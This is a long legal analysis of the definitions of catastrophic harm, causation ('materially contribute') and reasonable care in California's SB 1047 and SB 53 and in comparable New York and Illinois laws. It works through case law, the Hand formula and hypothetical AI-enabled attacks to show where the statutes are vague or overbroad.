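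The reporting deadline makes the losses harder to count. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Thirty firms would need months to add up their losses. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected in a letter quoted in the September analysis that a company may not have all the facts within 15 days. The act lets a developer amend its report later, but it does not specify what to do on day 15 if the losses so far come to $700 million and are still rising.

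### One incident or thirty?

Even if the full $1.2 billion counts, SB 53 requires it to arise "from a single incident", a phrase the act does not define. Most people would call it one incident if the model broke into all 30 firms on one night through a flaw in software they all used. But if it broke into the firms one at a time over six months, finding a new way into each, there would seem to be 30 incidents, none costing more than 4% of the threshold.

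The loss per incident is harder to determine if the model uses the same flaw against ten firms on each of three weekends. It is $1.2 billion if each flaw counts as one incident, $400 million if each weekend does, and $40 million if each victim does.

This problem also arises in insurance, because many policies pay up to a limit for each "occurrence". After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought in court over whether two planes hitting two towers were one occurrence or two, with billions of dollars at stake. The attacks counted as one occurrence under policies that defined the word broadly, but a jury found two under policies that left it undefined.

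The history of SB 53 favors a narrow reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July hearing analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that on July 8, 2025, the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* gives the same wording. By September 5, only "single incident" remained. Courts often infer from such a deletion that lawmakers did not want the missing words read back in, so the six-month campaign is probably outside the law. The narrower definition is also less certain, because under the July wording a court could have called the whole campaign a scheme without deciding where one incident ended and the next began.

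SB 1047 did not require the damage to come from a single incident. A June 2024 draft counted damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". A court could therefore have added up the losses of every critical infrastructure victim, such as a power company or a hospital. Thirteen such firms among the 30 would have been enough to reach the threshold, since 13 × $40 million is $520 million.

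The bill counted infrastructure as critical if losing it would be "debilitating" for security, public health or safety in the state. The definition does not settle whether to judge facilities such as hospitals one by one or together. Closing one rural hospital might have no debilitating effect outside its county, but closing 30 hospitals on the same day might well debilitate the state.

Another clause of SB 1047 applied regardless of the victims' industry. It covered $500 million of damage from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as extortion does, and aiding and abetting such a crime also counted.

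The table shows how three texts would treat different versions of the attack, assuming that the whole $1.2 billion counts as damage.

| Version of the attack | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, draft of July 8, 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model hits all 30 firms in one night through one flaw | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| An unsupervised model hits the firms one by one over six months | Covered | Covered, as a scheme or course of conduct | Probably not covered |
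| Criminals attack 30 power companies themselves, following a model's precise instructions | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Criminals attack 30 furniture makers in the same way | Arguable: the model aided a crime, but the criminals were supervising it | Covered | Not covered |

### "Meaningful" oversight and "expert-level" help

People direct the attack in the last two versions, and SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July draft had applied to any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". If criminals direct an attack themselves and use a model only to assist, the enacted cyberattack clause does not cover it, however much damage they do.

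"Meaningful" is open to argument. A criminal might choose the 30 targets, leave the model to break in, and check its progress once a day. A court could find that checking once a day is not meaningful oversight of a program that takes thousands of actions an hour. It could also find that the oversight was meaningful, because the criminal picked the victims and could have stopped the attack. Oddly, the more closely the criminal supervises an attack, the less likely it is to count under the definition. The definition also does not specify whose oversight matters. If the developer's own staff were monitoring the model and failed to notice the attack, the developer would have to argue, awkwardly, that its monitoring was meaningful.

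For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, SB 53 still covers assistance to people, but only if it is "expert-level". The committee's July analysis illustrates this by contrasting a search engine, which might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, with a frontier model, which could put that information together and guide the person through making a new one.

The comparison makes the extreme cases clear, but not those in between. A model might plan the purchase of laboratory equipment as well as a professional would, then make mistakes about growing the pathogen that a graduate student would catch. The definition doesn't settle whether expert-level help with one step is enough.

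Companies measure dangerous help in other ways. In documents the committee quotes, OpenAI's test is whether a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Google's is whether a model can cut the cost of a major cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's test is no more precise than California's, though it identifies who receives the help. Google's test covers cyberattacks, not weapons, but it includes a number that an evaluator could try to estimate.

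### The residual clause in SB 1047

SB 1047's list of critical harms ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". An earlier version, from the first half of 2024, covered "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Changing "threats" to "harms" helped a little, because a threat may never cause harm.

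Critics feared that officials would use the clause for purposes unrelated to catastrophe. For example, a governor furious about a fabricated image of a politician might call it a grave harm to public security and ask the attorney general to act against the model that made it. Some thought companies would censor their models long before any court ruled on the question. Defenders of the bill answered that an offensive image is far less severe than mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and that judges would apply the text as written.

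Judges interpret clauses like this using a rule called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". Under it, a catch-all at the end of a list covers only things similar to those on the list. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), for example, the US Supreme Court interpreted an exemption in the Federal Arbitration Act for "seamen, railroad employees, or any other class of workers" in interstate commerce. Read literally, the exemption could have covered most of the country's workforce. The Court limited it to transportation workers, because seamen and railroad employees work in transportation. California courts use the same rule.

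Under this rule, the fabricated image would almost certainly fall outside SB 1047. One of the three items on the list required mass casualties, and the other two required either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Each also involved a weapon, an attack or a crime.

The rule is less helpful when the harm is as large as those on the list but different in kind. If a hospital chain let a model set drug doses and an unforeseeable error killed 200 patients, a court could exclude the case because it involved no weapon, attack or crime. Or the court could reason that the legislators required only "comparable severity", and that 200 deaths are severe enough. Both readings are reasonable, so the clause was vague for accidents even if it was fairly clear for offensive images.

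The catch-all did fill a gap in SB 1047, because the weapons item required mass casualties and had no dollar threshold. If terrorists used a model to make a nerve agent and contaminated the Port of Los Angeles with it, they might kill nobody but cause $2 billion of damage. The weapons item would not have covered this case, but the catch-all probably would have. SB 53 covers the same case without a catch-all because its $1 billion threshold also applies to weapons.

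The clause only partly resembles the one struck down in *Johnson*, because SB 1047's list included a dollar figure. After a disaster, a judge could have compared the actual damage with $500 million.

A developer would have had more trouble with the clause before releasing a model. SB 1047 required a written procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Engineers can test whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent or attack a power grid, but they cannot design a test for grave harms in general. The bill did not specify what else a company was supposed to test for, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document favorable to the bill, restates the clause without giving any examples.

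### Did the bill cover phishing?

In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups urged legislators to vote against SB 1047. Under a heading about vagueness and overbreadth, the Chamber's *Floor Alert* objected that the definition of critical harm covered "automated phishing campaigns" (fake messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or money) as well as weapons of mass destruction.

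The complaint is correct about the kind of conduct. A model that takes people's money by sending fraudulent emails with little supervision does something that would be theft if a person did it. But the alert left out the requirement that the damage reach $500 million. If the average victim lost $1,000, the campaign would need 500,000 victims, far more than an ordinary phishing campaign has.

The critics could have made a better argument from how the bill counted damage. The clause on crimes by models had no time limit and did not require the damage to come from one incident. If 100 unconnected gangs each used the same model to steal $5 million, the thefts would total $500 million. The clause referred to damage from "an artificial intelligence model engaging in conduct", and it is unclear whether a court would have added the gangs' thefts together. A company with a very popular model might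 have had reason to worry about that possibility.

Legislators had also widened this clause over the summer. The June 2024 draft covered only conduct that would be a "serious or violent felony", and California's lists of serious and violent felonies don't include ordinary fraud. The final text extended the clause to any crime in the Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

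Phishing is an example of overbreadth, not vagueness, despite the alert's heading. A company could tell that a single $500 million phishing campaign would count, and the trade groups objected that it should not. It is hard to see why a law that counts $500 million of damage from an unsupervised model's crimes should exempt money stolen by email, although one can argue that a law about catastrophes should cover only new dangers and leave fraud to the police.

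### How SB 53 narrowed the definition

Lawmakers amended SB 53 on July 8, July 17, September 2 and September 5, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The July 8 text required death or serious injury to more than 100 people. The committee's amendments that month broadened the harm definition by lowering that figure to 50.

Most of the other changes made it narrower. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the narrowing of the bill to "opposition concerns". Besides dropping "scheme, or course of conduct" and cyberattacks that people direct, lawmakers:

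- replaced "serious or violent felony" with murder and assault, while keeping extortion and theft;
- changed "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- added the exceptions for share value, federal activity and public information;
- removed a separate definition of "dangerous capability".

The last change matters more than it may seem. The July text required the harm to arise from an incident "involving" a dangerous capability, which it defined as a model's capacity to do certain things. A lawyer could have argued that an incident involved a capability even if the model never used it. In the enacted text, the incident must involve a model "doing" one of the listed things.

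The enacted definition still includes "theft by false pretense", a category that includes phishing. But the theft must now exceed $1 billion, arise from a single incident and happen without meaningful human oversight. At $1,000 per victim, one incident would need more than a million victims. It is hard to imagine a phishing campaign that would qualify, so the amendments almost completely resolved this complaint.

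By September the trade groups had shifted their criticism to another part of the bill. In the letter quoted in the committee's analysis, the Chamber and two technology associations welcomed the recent amendments but objected to the protection for employees who report that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. They called these terms "inherently subjective" and asked for a clear threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk causes some of the uncertainty, and "specific and substantial danger" adds more. The act reduces the problem for employees, who need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. An employee who reasonably estimates 60 deaths keeps protection even if a court would have counted 45.

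The amendments reduced overbreadth more than vagueness. SB 53 omits "mass casualties" and the residual clause, the two least definite parts of SB 1047's list of harms. But it uses "single incident" and "no meaningful human oversight", which are harder to apply than the phrases they replaced. Legislators could fix "single incident" fairly easily, for example by treating all attacks that use the same flaw within 30 days as one incident. The number of days would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies would know how to count incidents.

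New York's original bill did not limit the harm to one incident. Cooley notes that the 2026 amendment added this limit by adopting California's definition. Illinois uses the same wording. Each state's courts have the final word on that state's law, so a California ruling that the three weekends of attacks were one incident would not bind a judge in New York or Illinois.

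## "Materially enable" and "materially contribute": when a model counts as a cause

In the attacks that worry legislators most, a person makes the weapon and a model only helps. A legal definition has to specify how much help makes the model a cause of the harm. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". SB 53 and the laws copied from it cover a risk that a developer's work on a model, or release of it, will "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage.

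### How much help is "material"?

Suppose an attacker makes a nerve agent and kills 60 people, and investigators find months of conversations with a model. The model corrected the spelling in a threatening letter, explained a chapter of a chemistry textbook and worked out why one batch had failed. Almost everyone would agree that correcting the spelling made no difference and that explaining the failed batch did. People would disagree about the textbook chapter.

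Critics base their objection on cases like that one. The law counts only help above some threshold, but legislators never specified it. A developer has to make its decisions before release, when no attacker has used the model yet, so it cannot know which uses will count against it. Under SB 1047, a wrong guess could have led a developer to release a model that the bill prohibited.

Only part of this objection is about vagueness. Even if the law specified exactly how much help counts, developers would not know what strangers were going to ask for, which is uncertainty about facts. The law is vague because people could still disagree after an attack, with every conversation in evidence, about whether the textbook chapter was a material contribution.

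Courts can work with the word "material." In securities law, they have for decades treated a fact as material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. SB 53 uses the word in much the same way when it forbids "materially false or misleading" statements. But that test is about how information affects a decision, and it doesn't give courts a way to measure a tool's contribution to a crime.

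The change of verb from "enable" in SB 1047 to "contribute" in SB 53 also matters. To enable something usually means to make it possible, but a model can contribute to something that might have happened anyway. If an attacker could already have made the nerve agent from library books, a lawyer could argue that the model contributed to the attack without enabling it. On that reading, SB 53 requires less help from the model than SB 1047 did.

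### An attacker with a 5% chance

Even with exact figures for how much a model helps, "material" can have several meanings. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success working alone, 4% with tools that are already available, and 5% with a new model. (These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones this precisely.)

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to working alone | 5% ÷ 2% | 2.5 times the chance |
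| Difference from working alone | 5% − 2% | 3 percentage points |
| Margin over the available tools | 5% − 4% | 1 percentage point |

Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 5%. The ratio makes the help look large, but it would be the same if the chance rose from 2 in a million to 5 in a million, and few people would call that material. The difference looks small, since the attacker still fails 95 times out of 100. It looks larger if a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, because three percentage points are then worth 30 expected deaths per attempt. The margin is smaller than the difference, at one extra success in 100 attempts.

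The margin seems the fairest measure for a single company, since a developer should not be held responsible for help that the attacker could have got elsewhere. But it works badly when several companies each add a little risk. If five developers in turn release models that each add one percentage point to the attacker's chance of success, that chance rises from 4% to 9%. A court that considered one point immaterial would have to find that none of the five had materially contributed, though together they more than doubled the risk.

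Supporters of SB 1047 did not settle on one measure either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favored the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that legislators added "materially" to rule out small contributions, and that the model's part had to be "robust and counterfactually important". He later wrote in the guide that "there cannot have been alternative means", which is a much stricter test. The new model in the example would not meet it, because the attacker already had tools that worked almost as well. The bill itself excluded some information that people could find elsewhere, but it had no general exception for attackers with other options, such as hiring a chemist.

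A legislature could remove this vagueness by choosing a measure and a number. For example, it could define a material contribution as one that raises an attacker's chance of success by at least a quarter compared with the tools already available. The new model would just qualify, since 5% is a quarter more than 4%. But a developer still might not know whether its model met the definition. In an experiment with volunteers attempting a harmless substitute task, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 5% at the usual level of statistical significance.

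### What negligence law would make of the phrase

To interpret undefined causal terms like "materially enable" and "materially contribute," courts would probably start with negligence cases, where judges have long had to decide when one person's conduct caused another's injury.

The basic test is but-for causation: conduct counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the attack succeeds, and that anyone who could succeed with the older tools could also succeed with the new model. Of every five attackers who succeed with the new model, four would have succeeded with the older tools. The chance that the attack would have failed without the model is therefore 20%, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. If the older tools did not exist, the chance would be 60%, and the model would pass the test.

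Courts have used this arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. In 1995, a federal appeals court applying California law required statistical evidence that Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness, had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The new model raises the attacker's chance by only a quarter. If "materially enable" means but-for causation, a developer would rarely be responsible for a model that is slightly more helpful than what came before.

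The US Supreme Court preferred the but-for test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), partly because the alternative was too indefinite. Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to a man who died after taking several drugs. Medical experts said the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say the man would have lived without it. Burrage faced a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug, and the government argued that a contribution was enough. Justice Scalia objected that this standard left unclear whether the drug had to make death 50%, 15% or 5% more likely.

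The passage strongly supports critics of the AI laws, since the same questions apply to "materially contribute". But in *Burrage* the Court interpreted a criminal statute and did not strike it down. The Court also observed that Congress could have written the law to cover a crime that "contributes to" a death, which is the verb California's legislators chose.

California's test for causation in negligence cases is looser. The defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, and in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997) the state's supreme court said that the contribution need only be more than "negligible or theoretical". The worker in that case had developed lung cancer after breathing asbestos from many companies' products. Nobody could tell which company's fibers had caused the cancer, so the court allowed the family to prove causation by showing that one company's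 product had been a substantial factor in raising the worker's risk.

By that standard, raising an attacker's chance of success from 4% to 5% might well be enough. A developer would reply that the asbestos rule exists because nobody can trace a fiber, whereas investigators can read the attacker's exchanges with a model. California's standard jury instructions also include an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A judge who includes that sentence brings back most of the but-for test.

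In negligence law, a third person's crime may break the chain of causation, but usually not when that sort of crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. Two California Supreme Court cases suggest how courts would treat a powerful AI model. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a thief took a car that had the key in it and injured a motorcyclist, and the court refused to hold the car's owner liable. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, some young men started an unlocked bulldozer at night, could not stop it and abandoned it, and it injured people. The court held that the owners could be liable, because a runaway bulldozer is unusually dangerous and they should have expected someone to meddle with theirs.

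A model that can help make a nerve agent is more like the bulldozer than the car, so the attacker's crime probably would not excuse the developer. But foreseeability does not determine how much help is material, since a developer can also foresee that criminals will use its model for minor tasks such as checking their spelling.

Of these tests, the substantial-factor test is the most likely reading of "materially contribute", because its wording is the closest and California juries already use it. A court could apply it without inventing a new test, which matters because the Supreme Court in *Connally* treated a settled common-law meaning as one way to save an uncertain phrase. The test would still leave the example open to argument.

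### Accomplices, guns and terrorists

A developer might prefer the law on aiding and abetting, which is much harder to violate by accident. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of Nawras Alassaf sued Twitter, Facebook and Google after an ISIS attacker killed Alassaf and 38 other people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family argued that the companies had let ISIS recruit and raise money on their sites and their algorithms had recommended its posts.

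A federal law allowed victims of international terrorism to sue anyone who aids and abets it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". A family used it to sue Twitter and other tech companies over an ISIS attack on a nightclub, and the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court read "aids and abets" as requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had treated ISIS like their other users, and the family had not connected the companies' services closely enough to the attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that helping an organization in general is not enough, because the defendant must help someone commit the particular wrong.

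The Court reached a similar result in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they helped dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to stop from breaking the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Mexico had not named the dealers who broke the law. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) reports that Mexico complained of lawful practices across the industry that made "unspecified downstream violations" easier.

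If "materially enable" meant aiding and abetting, a developer that offered everyone the same model on the same terms would almost never be responsible for what a stranger did with it. It might be responsible if its staff discovered a particular plot and kept the attacker's account open. The percentages in the example would matter much less, because the court would look mainly at what the developer knew and intended.

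This reading would make the terms clearer, but it fits the laws poorly. SB 1047 was about companies that fail to take reasonable care, and a company can be careless without joining anyone's crime. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* interpreted federal statutes and did not hold that the Constitution prevents a state from making companies take precautions against misuse. A website that carries a terrorist's posts is also not doing quite the same thing as a model that writes new instructions in answer to an attacker's questions.

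In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to a federal law that made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to knowingly give "material support or resources" to an organization the US government had designated as terrorist. American activists brought the challenge because they wanted to teach members of one such organization, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. They argued that four of the terms describing such support, including "training" and "personnel", were too vague, but they did not challenge the word "material". The three dissenting justices objected on free-speech grounds but agreed that the law was not too vague.

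"Material" in that law describes the kind of help, not the amount. Congress defined the phrase with a list that includes money, weapons, training and expert advice, and exempted only medicine and religious materials, so an hour of training counts just as a year does. If courts read the AI laws this way, even the one-point margin would count, provided the model gave the right kind of help. That reading seems unlikely, because the AI laws have no such list and use "materially" to describe how much a model enables or contributes.

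*Humanitarian Law Project* only partly helps defenders of the AI laws. The Court upheld a law with far heavier penalties, but it relied on Congress's definitions and on the requirement that a person know about the organization's terrorism. The AI laws do not define "materially", and "materially contribute" does not require any knowledge of the attacker. Congress's definition of "training" might be worth borrowing, because it covers teaching a specific skill as opposed to general knowledge. Under that distinction, the law would cover the advice about the failed batch but not the textbook chapter.

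### Information that anyone could find

*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) recounts that critics called early drafts of SB 1047 too vague about when an AI system had meaningfully caused a disaster. The bill's sponsors responded mainly by adding exceptions for cases in which the system only produced information available elsewhere. Salib, a law professor who supported the bill, also argued that such objections easily turn into objections to any law, because all laws contain some broad terms.

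The exclusion clearly protects a developer whose model repeats an encyclopedia's account of how nerve agents affect the body. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies when the model makes public information easier to use.

SB 1047 excluded information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", but it did not specify whether "accessible" meant that people could obtain the information or that they could understand it. Suppose a working method is scattered across 40 technical papers. A developer would argue that the method is accessible because anyone can download the papers for free. The attorney general would answer that the finished method was never accessible to an ordinary person, who would not know which papers to choose or how to read them.

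SB 53 drops the reference to an ordinary person. Under the new test, the information must be publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form", according to AGORA's copy of the act. This handles the 40 papers better, because a step-by-step guide is plainly not similar in form to a pile of journal articles. Other cases are still difficult. If the method appears in one paper, written in Russian, a court would have to decide whether an English translation has a substantially similar form. The new phrase is still an improvement, because a judge can compare two documents more easily than examine an ordinary person's mind.

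The two exclusions also differ in which sources they count. SB 1047 counted any source other than a model covered by the bill or a derivative of one, so an answer from a cheaper chatbot could make the information public. SB 53 counts only sources other than a foundation model, which rules out most chatbots. In the example, suppose the available tools are textbooks, a search engine and a small chatbot, and that removing the chatbot would lower the attacker's chance from 4% to 3%. If a court used the exclusions to decide what to compare the new model with, the model would add one percentage point under SB 1047 and two under SB 53.

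Under SB 53's comparison, developers don't have to check what every rival's chatbot will reveal. The comparison may also be too broad, since a company cannot use this exception for an answer that 20 other chatbots already give. The company would instead have to argue that its own model made no material contribution, and the dispute would again depend on the meaning of "material", which is undefined.

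Both exclusions cover only information. If a model also helped by running software or ordering supplies, neither exclusion would apply to that help, even if a person could have done the same work in an afternoon.

### A model inside another program

People often build models into larger programs, which raises the problem of how to divide responsibility between the parts. For example, criminals might add a model to a hacking program that can already break into power companies, and use the model only to translate the program's menus. California's SB 1047 excluded harm from such a combination if the model "did not materially contribute" to what the other program could do.

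Under the rule, a court would compare what the other software could do with and without the model. The translated menus would fall outside the law. But the rule explains one "materially" with another. If the model made that software 25% more likely to get past a company's defenses, the court would still have to decide whether that was a material contribution.

SB 53's version of the exception is less useful. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The main definition already requires a material contribution to the deaths or damage, so the exception adds little beyond a reminder to consider the model separately from the other software.

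SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace critical harms to the model that caused them. Better records would help show which company's model an attacker used, but not whether the model's help was material.

### New York's test for harm by someone else

New York's first RAISE Act came closest to defining causation for cases where a person inflicts the harm. In AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), harm by an "intervening human actor" counts only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the person's act was a foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm.

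"Substantial factor" is the most useful part. It does not set a numerical threshold, but lawyers can look up decades of decisions that apply it, which they cannot do for "materially enabled".

"Probable consequence" introduces a new difficulty, because the answer depends on whether a court considers one user or all of them. Suppose a model has 100 million users, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance of using it to attempt an attack during the year. It is extremely improbable that any particular user will do so. The chance that at least one will is

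1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 63%.

An attempt is therefore a probable consequence of releasing the model to everyone, but not of giving it to the person who made the attempt. If the court asks about a successful attack, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, the probability across all users falls to about 5%. A court might avoid the arithmetic by reading "probable" to mean little more than "foreseeable", but then the word would add almost nothing to the test.

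The condition about prevention protects developers from blame for harm that no sensible precaution would have stopped. It is easy to misread. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes New York's bill as requiring that the harm could not have been reasonably prevented, when the bill required that it could have been. The condition makes sense, but it depends on which precautions are reasonable, so part of the uncertainty about causation becomes uncertainty about the developer's duty of care.

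The Future of Privacy Forum is right that SB 53 lacks these conditions and so applies a broader standard. New York dropped them in the agreed amendment that adopted California's wording. This made the law less specific on causation, although Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

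The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of that amendment, kept a clause from the original that lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Because an attacker is responsible in every such case, the developer could always make this argument, but the clause does not settle whether the developer's model also materially contributed.

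Illinois legislators also drafted alternatives in two other bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* used "caused or materially enabled", and the other bill included a rule for harm by an intervening human actor. The enacted Illinois law instead uses California's "materially contribute". Courts in all three states will therefore have to supply their own test when a person uses a model to do harm.

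## "Unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care": how safe is safe enough

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act banned the release of a model only if the risk of catastrophic harm was "unreasonable". A company could therefore have been allowed to release a model even if everyone agreed that it could materially help someone cause a catastrophe. SB 1047 also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent such harm, and the RAISE Act required "appropriate safeguards". Neither bill gave a number for how much risk was too much or how much care was enough.

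### The Hand formula

In negligence law, reasonable care is the care that a sensible person would take in the same situation. Someone who takes less must pay for the injuries that result. Judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor, drifted into a tanker, and sank after the tanker's propeller broke a hole in it. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to pump out the water. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard.

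Hand's answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the size of the loss if it did (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is at fault if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. The probability rises in a storm or a crowded harbor. The burden includes more than wages because, as Hand wrote in *Carroll Towing*, "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The harbor was busy with wartime traffic, so Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

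The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose a developer could remove the risk of a $1 billion harm by spending $500,000 on a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses. If the chance of that harm is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10,000, and the developer does not have to buy the filter. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 million, and the developer must buy it. In this example, the threshold *t* above which the law forbids a risk is therefore *B* ÷ *L*, or 1 in 2,000, even though no legislature wrote that number down.

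A court can include deaths in the formula too, if it is willing to assign them a dollar value. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, 100 deaths come to $1.3 billion, close to the $1 billion that New York's legislators listed alongside 100 deaths in June 2025.

Experts could easily differ over the chance of harm by a factor of 100. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. Individuals within each group were further apart than the two medians. Two experts could agree about the law, the price of the filter and the size of the harm, and still disagree about whether the developer must buy the filter. The word "reasonable" is usable in such a case, but the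 chance of harm is unknown.

The formula still gives some guidance when the true probability is unknown. Suppose the developer thinks 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely to be the true chance. The average expected loss is then $505,000, slightly more than the filter's $500,000 cost, so the developer should buy it. But if a test could show which figure was right, the developer would need the filter only half the time. Its average cost, including the small risk it would accept without the filter, would fall to $255,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $245,000 for the test. A court may never learn the true probability, but it can find out whether the developer skipped a $50,000 test. SB 1047 pointed courts toward that question by listing the rigor of a developer's investigation among the considerations in judging reasonable care.

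### Careful but still too dangerous

Reasonable care concerns each precaution, but the release ban concerned the risk that remained after the developer had taken them all. Suppose a model still has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $1 billion harm, and no further safeguard would help. The expected loss is $100 million. Under negligence law, a risk is traditionally unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the activity. Releasing the model would therefore be unreasonable if its benefits were worth $50 million, but not if they were worth $500 million.

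The second answer would appall many people. A judge who looked only at the danger would forbid release in both cases. Neither bill specified whether benefits count, which is the kind of gap that led the Supreme Court to strike down the ban on unreasonable prices in *Cohen Grocery*. The common-law meaning of the phrase helps defenders because it includes benefits, but it doesn't settle whether the developer's own profits count as much as the benefits to its users.

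An earlier draft of the RAISE Act required outside audits. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, policy analyst Will Rinehart (2025) asked why a model that passed one should also have to meet a separate reasonableness test. The difference between care and remaining risk explains why. An audit can show that a company did everything in its safety plan, but the model may still be too dangerous to release, for example because the plan was weak or because no known safeguard works.

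### Is it ever reasonable to release?

In its August 2024 alert, the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether releasing a model is ever reasonable if the developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility of a critical harm" that a third party might later cause. Under the Hand formula, it clearly can be. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 billion harm is an expected harm of $10,000, so the developer would not have to buy a $500,000 filter, let alone withhold the model. Mowshowitz made the same point about the final bill, which did not require anyone to prove a model safe or prevent every harm.

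Critics had a slightly stronger case against earlier drafts of SB 1047, which required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Opponents at Caltech called proving safety "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the draft expressly said reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" anyway. According to Brookings, the change probably made the bill less demanding about safety but more predictable, since courts have centuries of precedent on reasonable care.

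The Chamber's question is harder to answer when the possible loss is enormous. *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (Rinehart, 2024) quotes a commenter on the blog *Astral Codex Ten* who applied the Hand formula to human extinction. If the loss is infinite, a developer must take every precaution it can. If the loss is $100 trillion, the commenter's estimate of the value of the world economy, a 10% chance of it would justify spending up to $10 trillion on precautions.

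The calculation leaves out how much a precaution would help. A developer doesn't have to spend $10 trillion on something that barely lowers the risk. But the critics are right that the formula stops being useful at this scale. With $100 trillion at stake, a $500,000 filter is worth buying if it lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 200 million, and nobody can measure a change that small. If the loss is infinite, the formula requires every precaution that lowers the risk at all, including never releasing the model.

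But courts would rarely have to do this calculation. The bills covered harms starting at hundreds of millions of dollars or 100 casualties, and the commenter conceded that nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. A judge could apply the formula to a $1 billion cyberattack without putting a value on humanity's survival.

### The case against a reasonableness standard

A broader objection is that "reasonable" may work for barges but not for frontier AI. It depends on four premises:

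- AI developers have no settled safety practice for a court to compare a company with.
- Nobody has an agreed way to measure the risk.
- The harms have never happened, so there is no record of past accidents.
- A court will judge the company after a disaster, when the disaster looks more predictable than it did before.

If these are all true, critics argue, a developer cannot know before release what the law requires.

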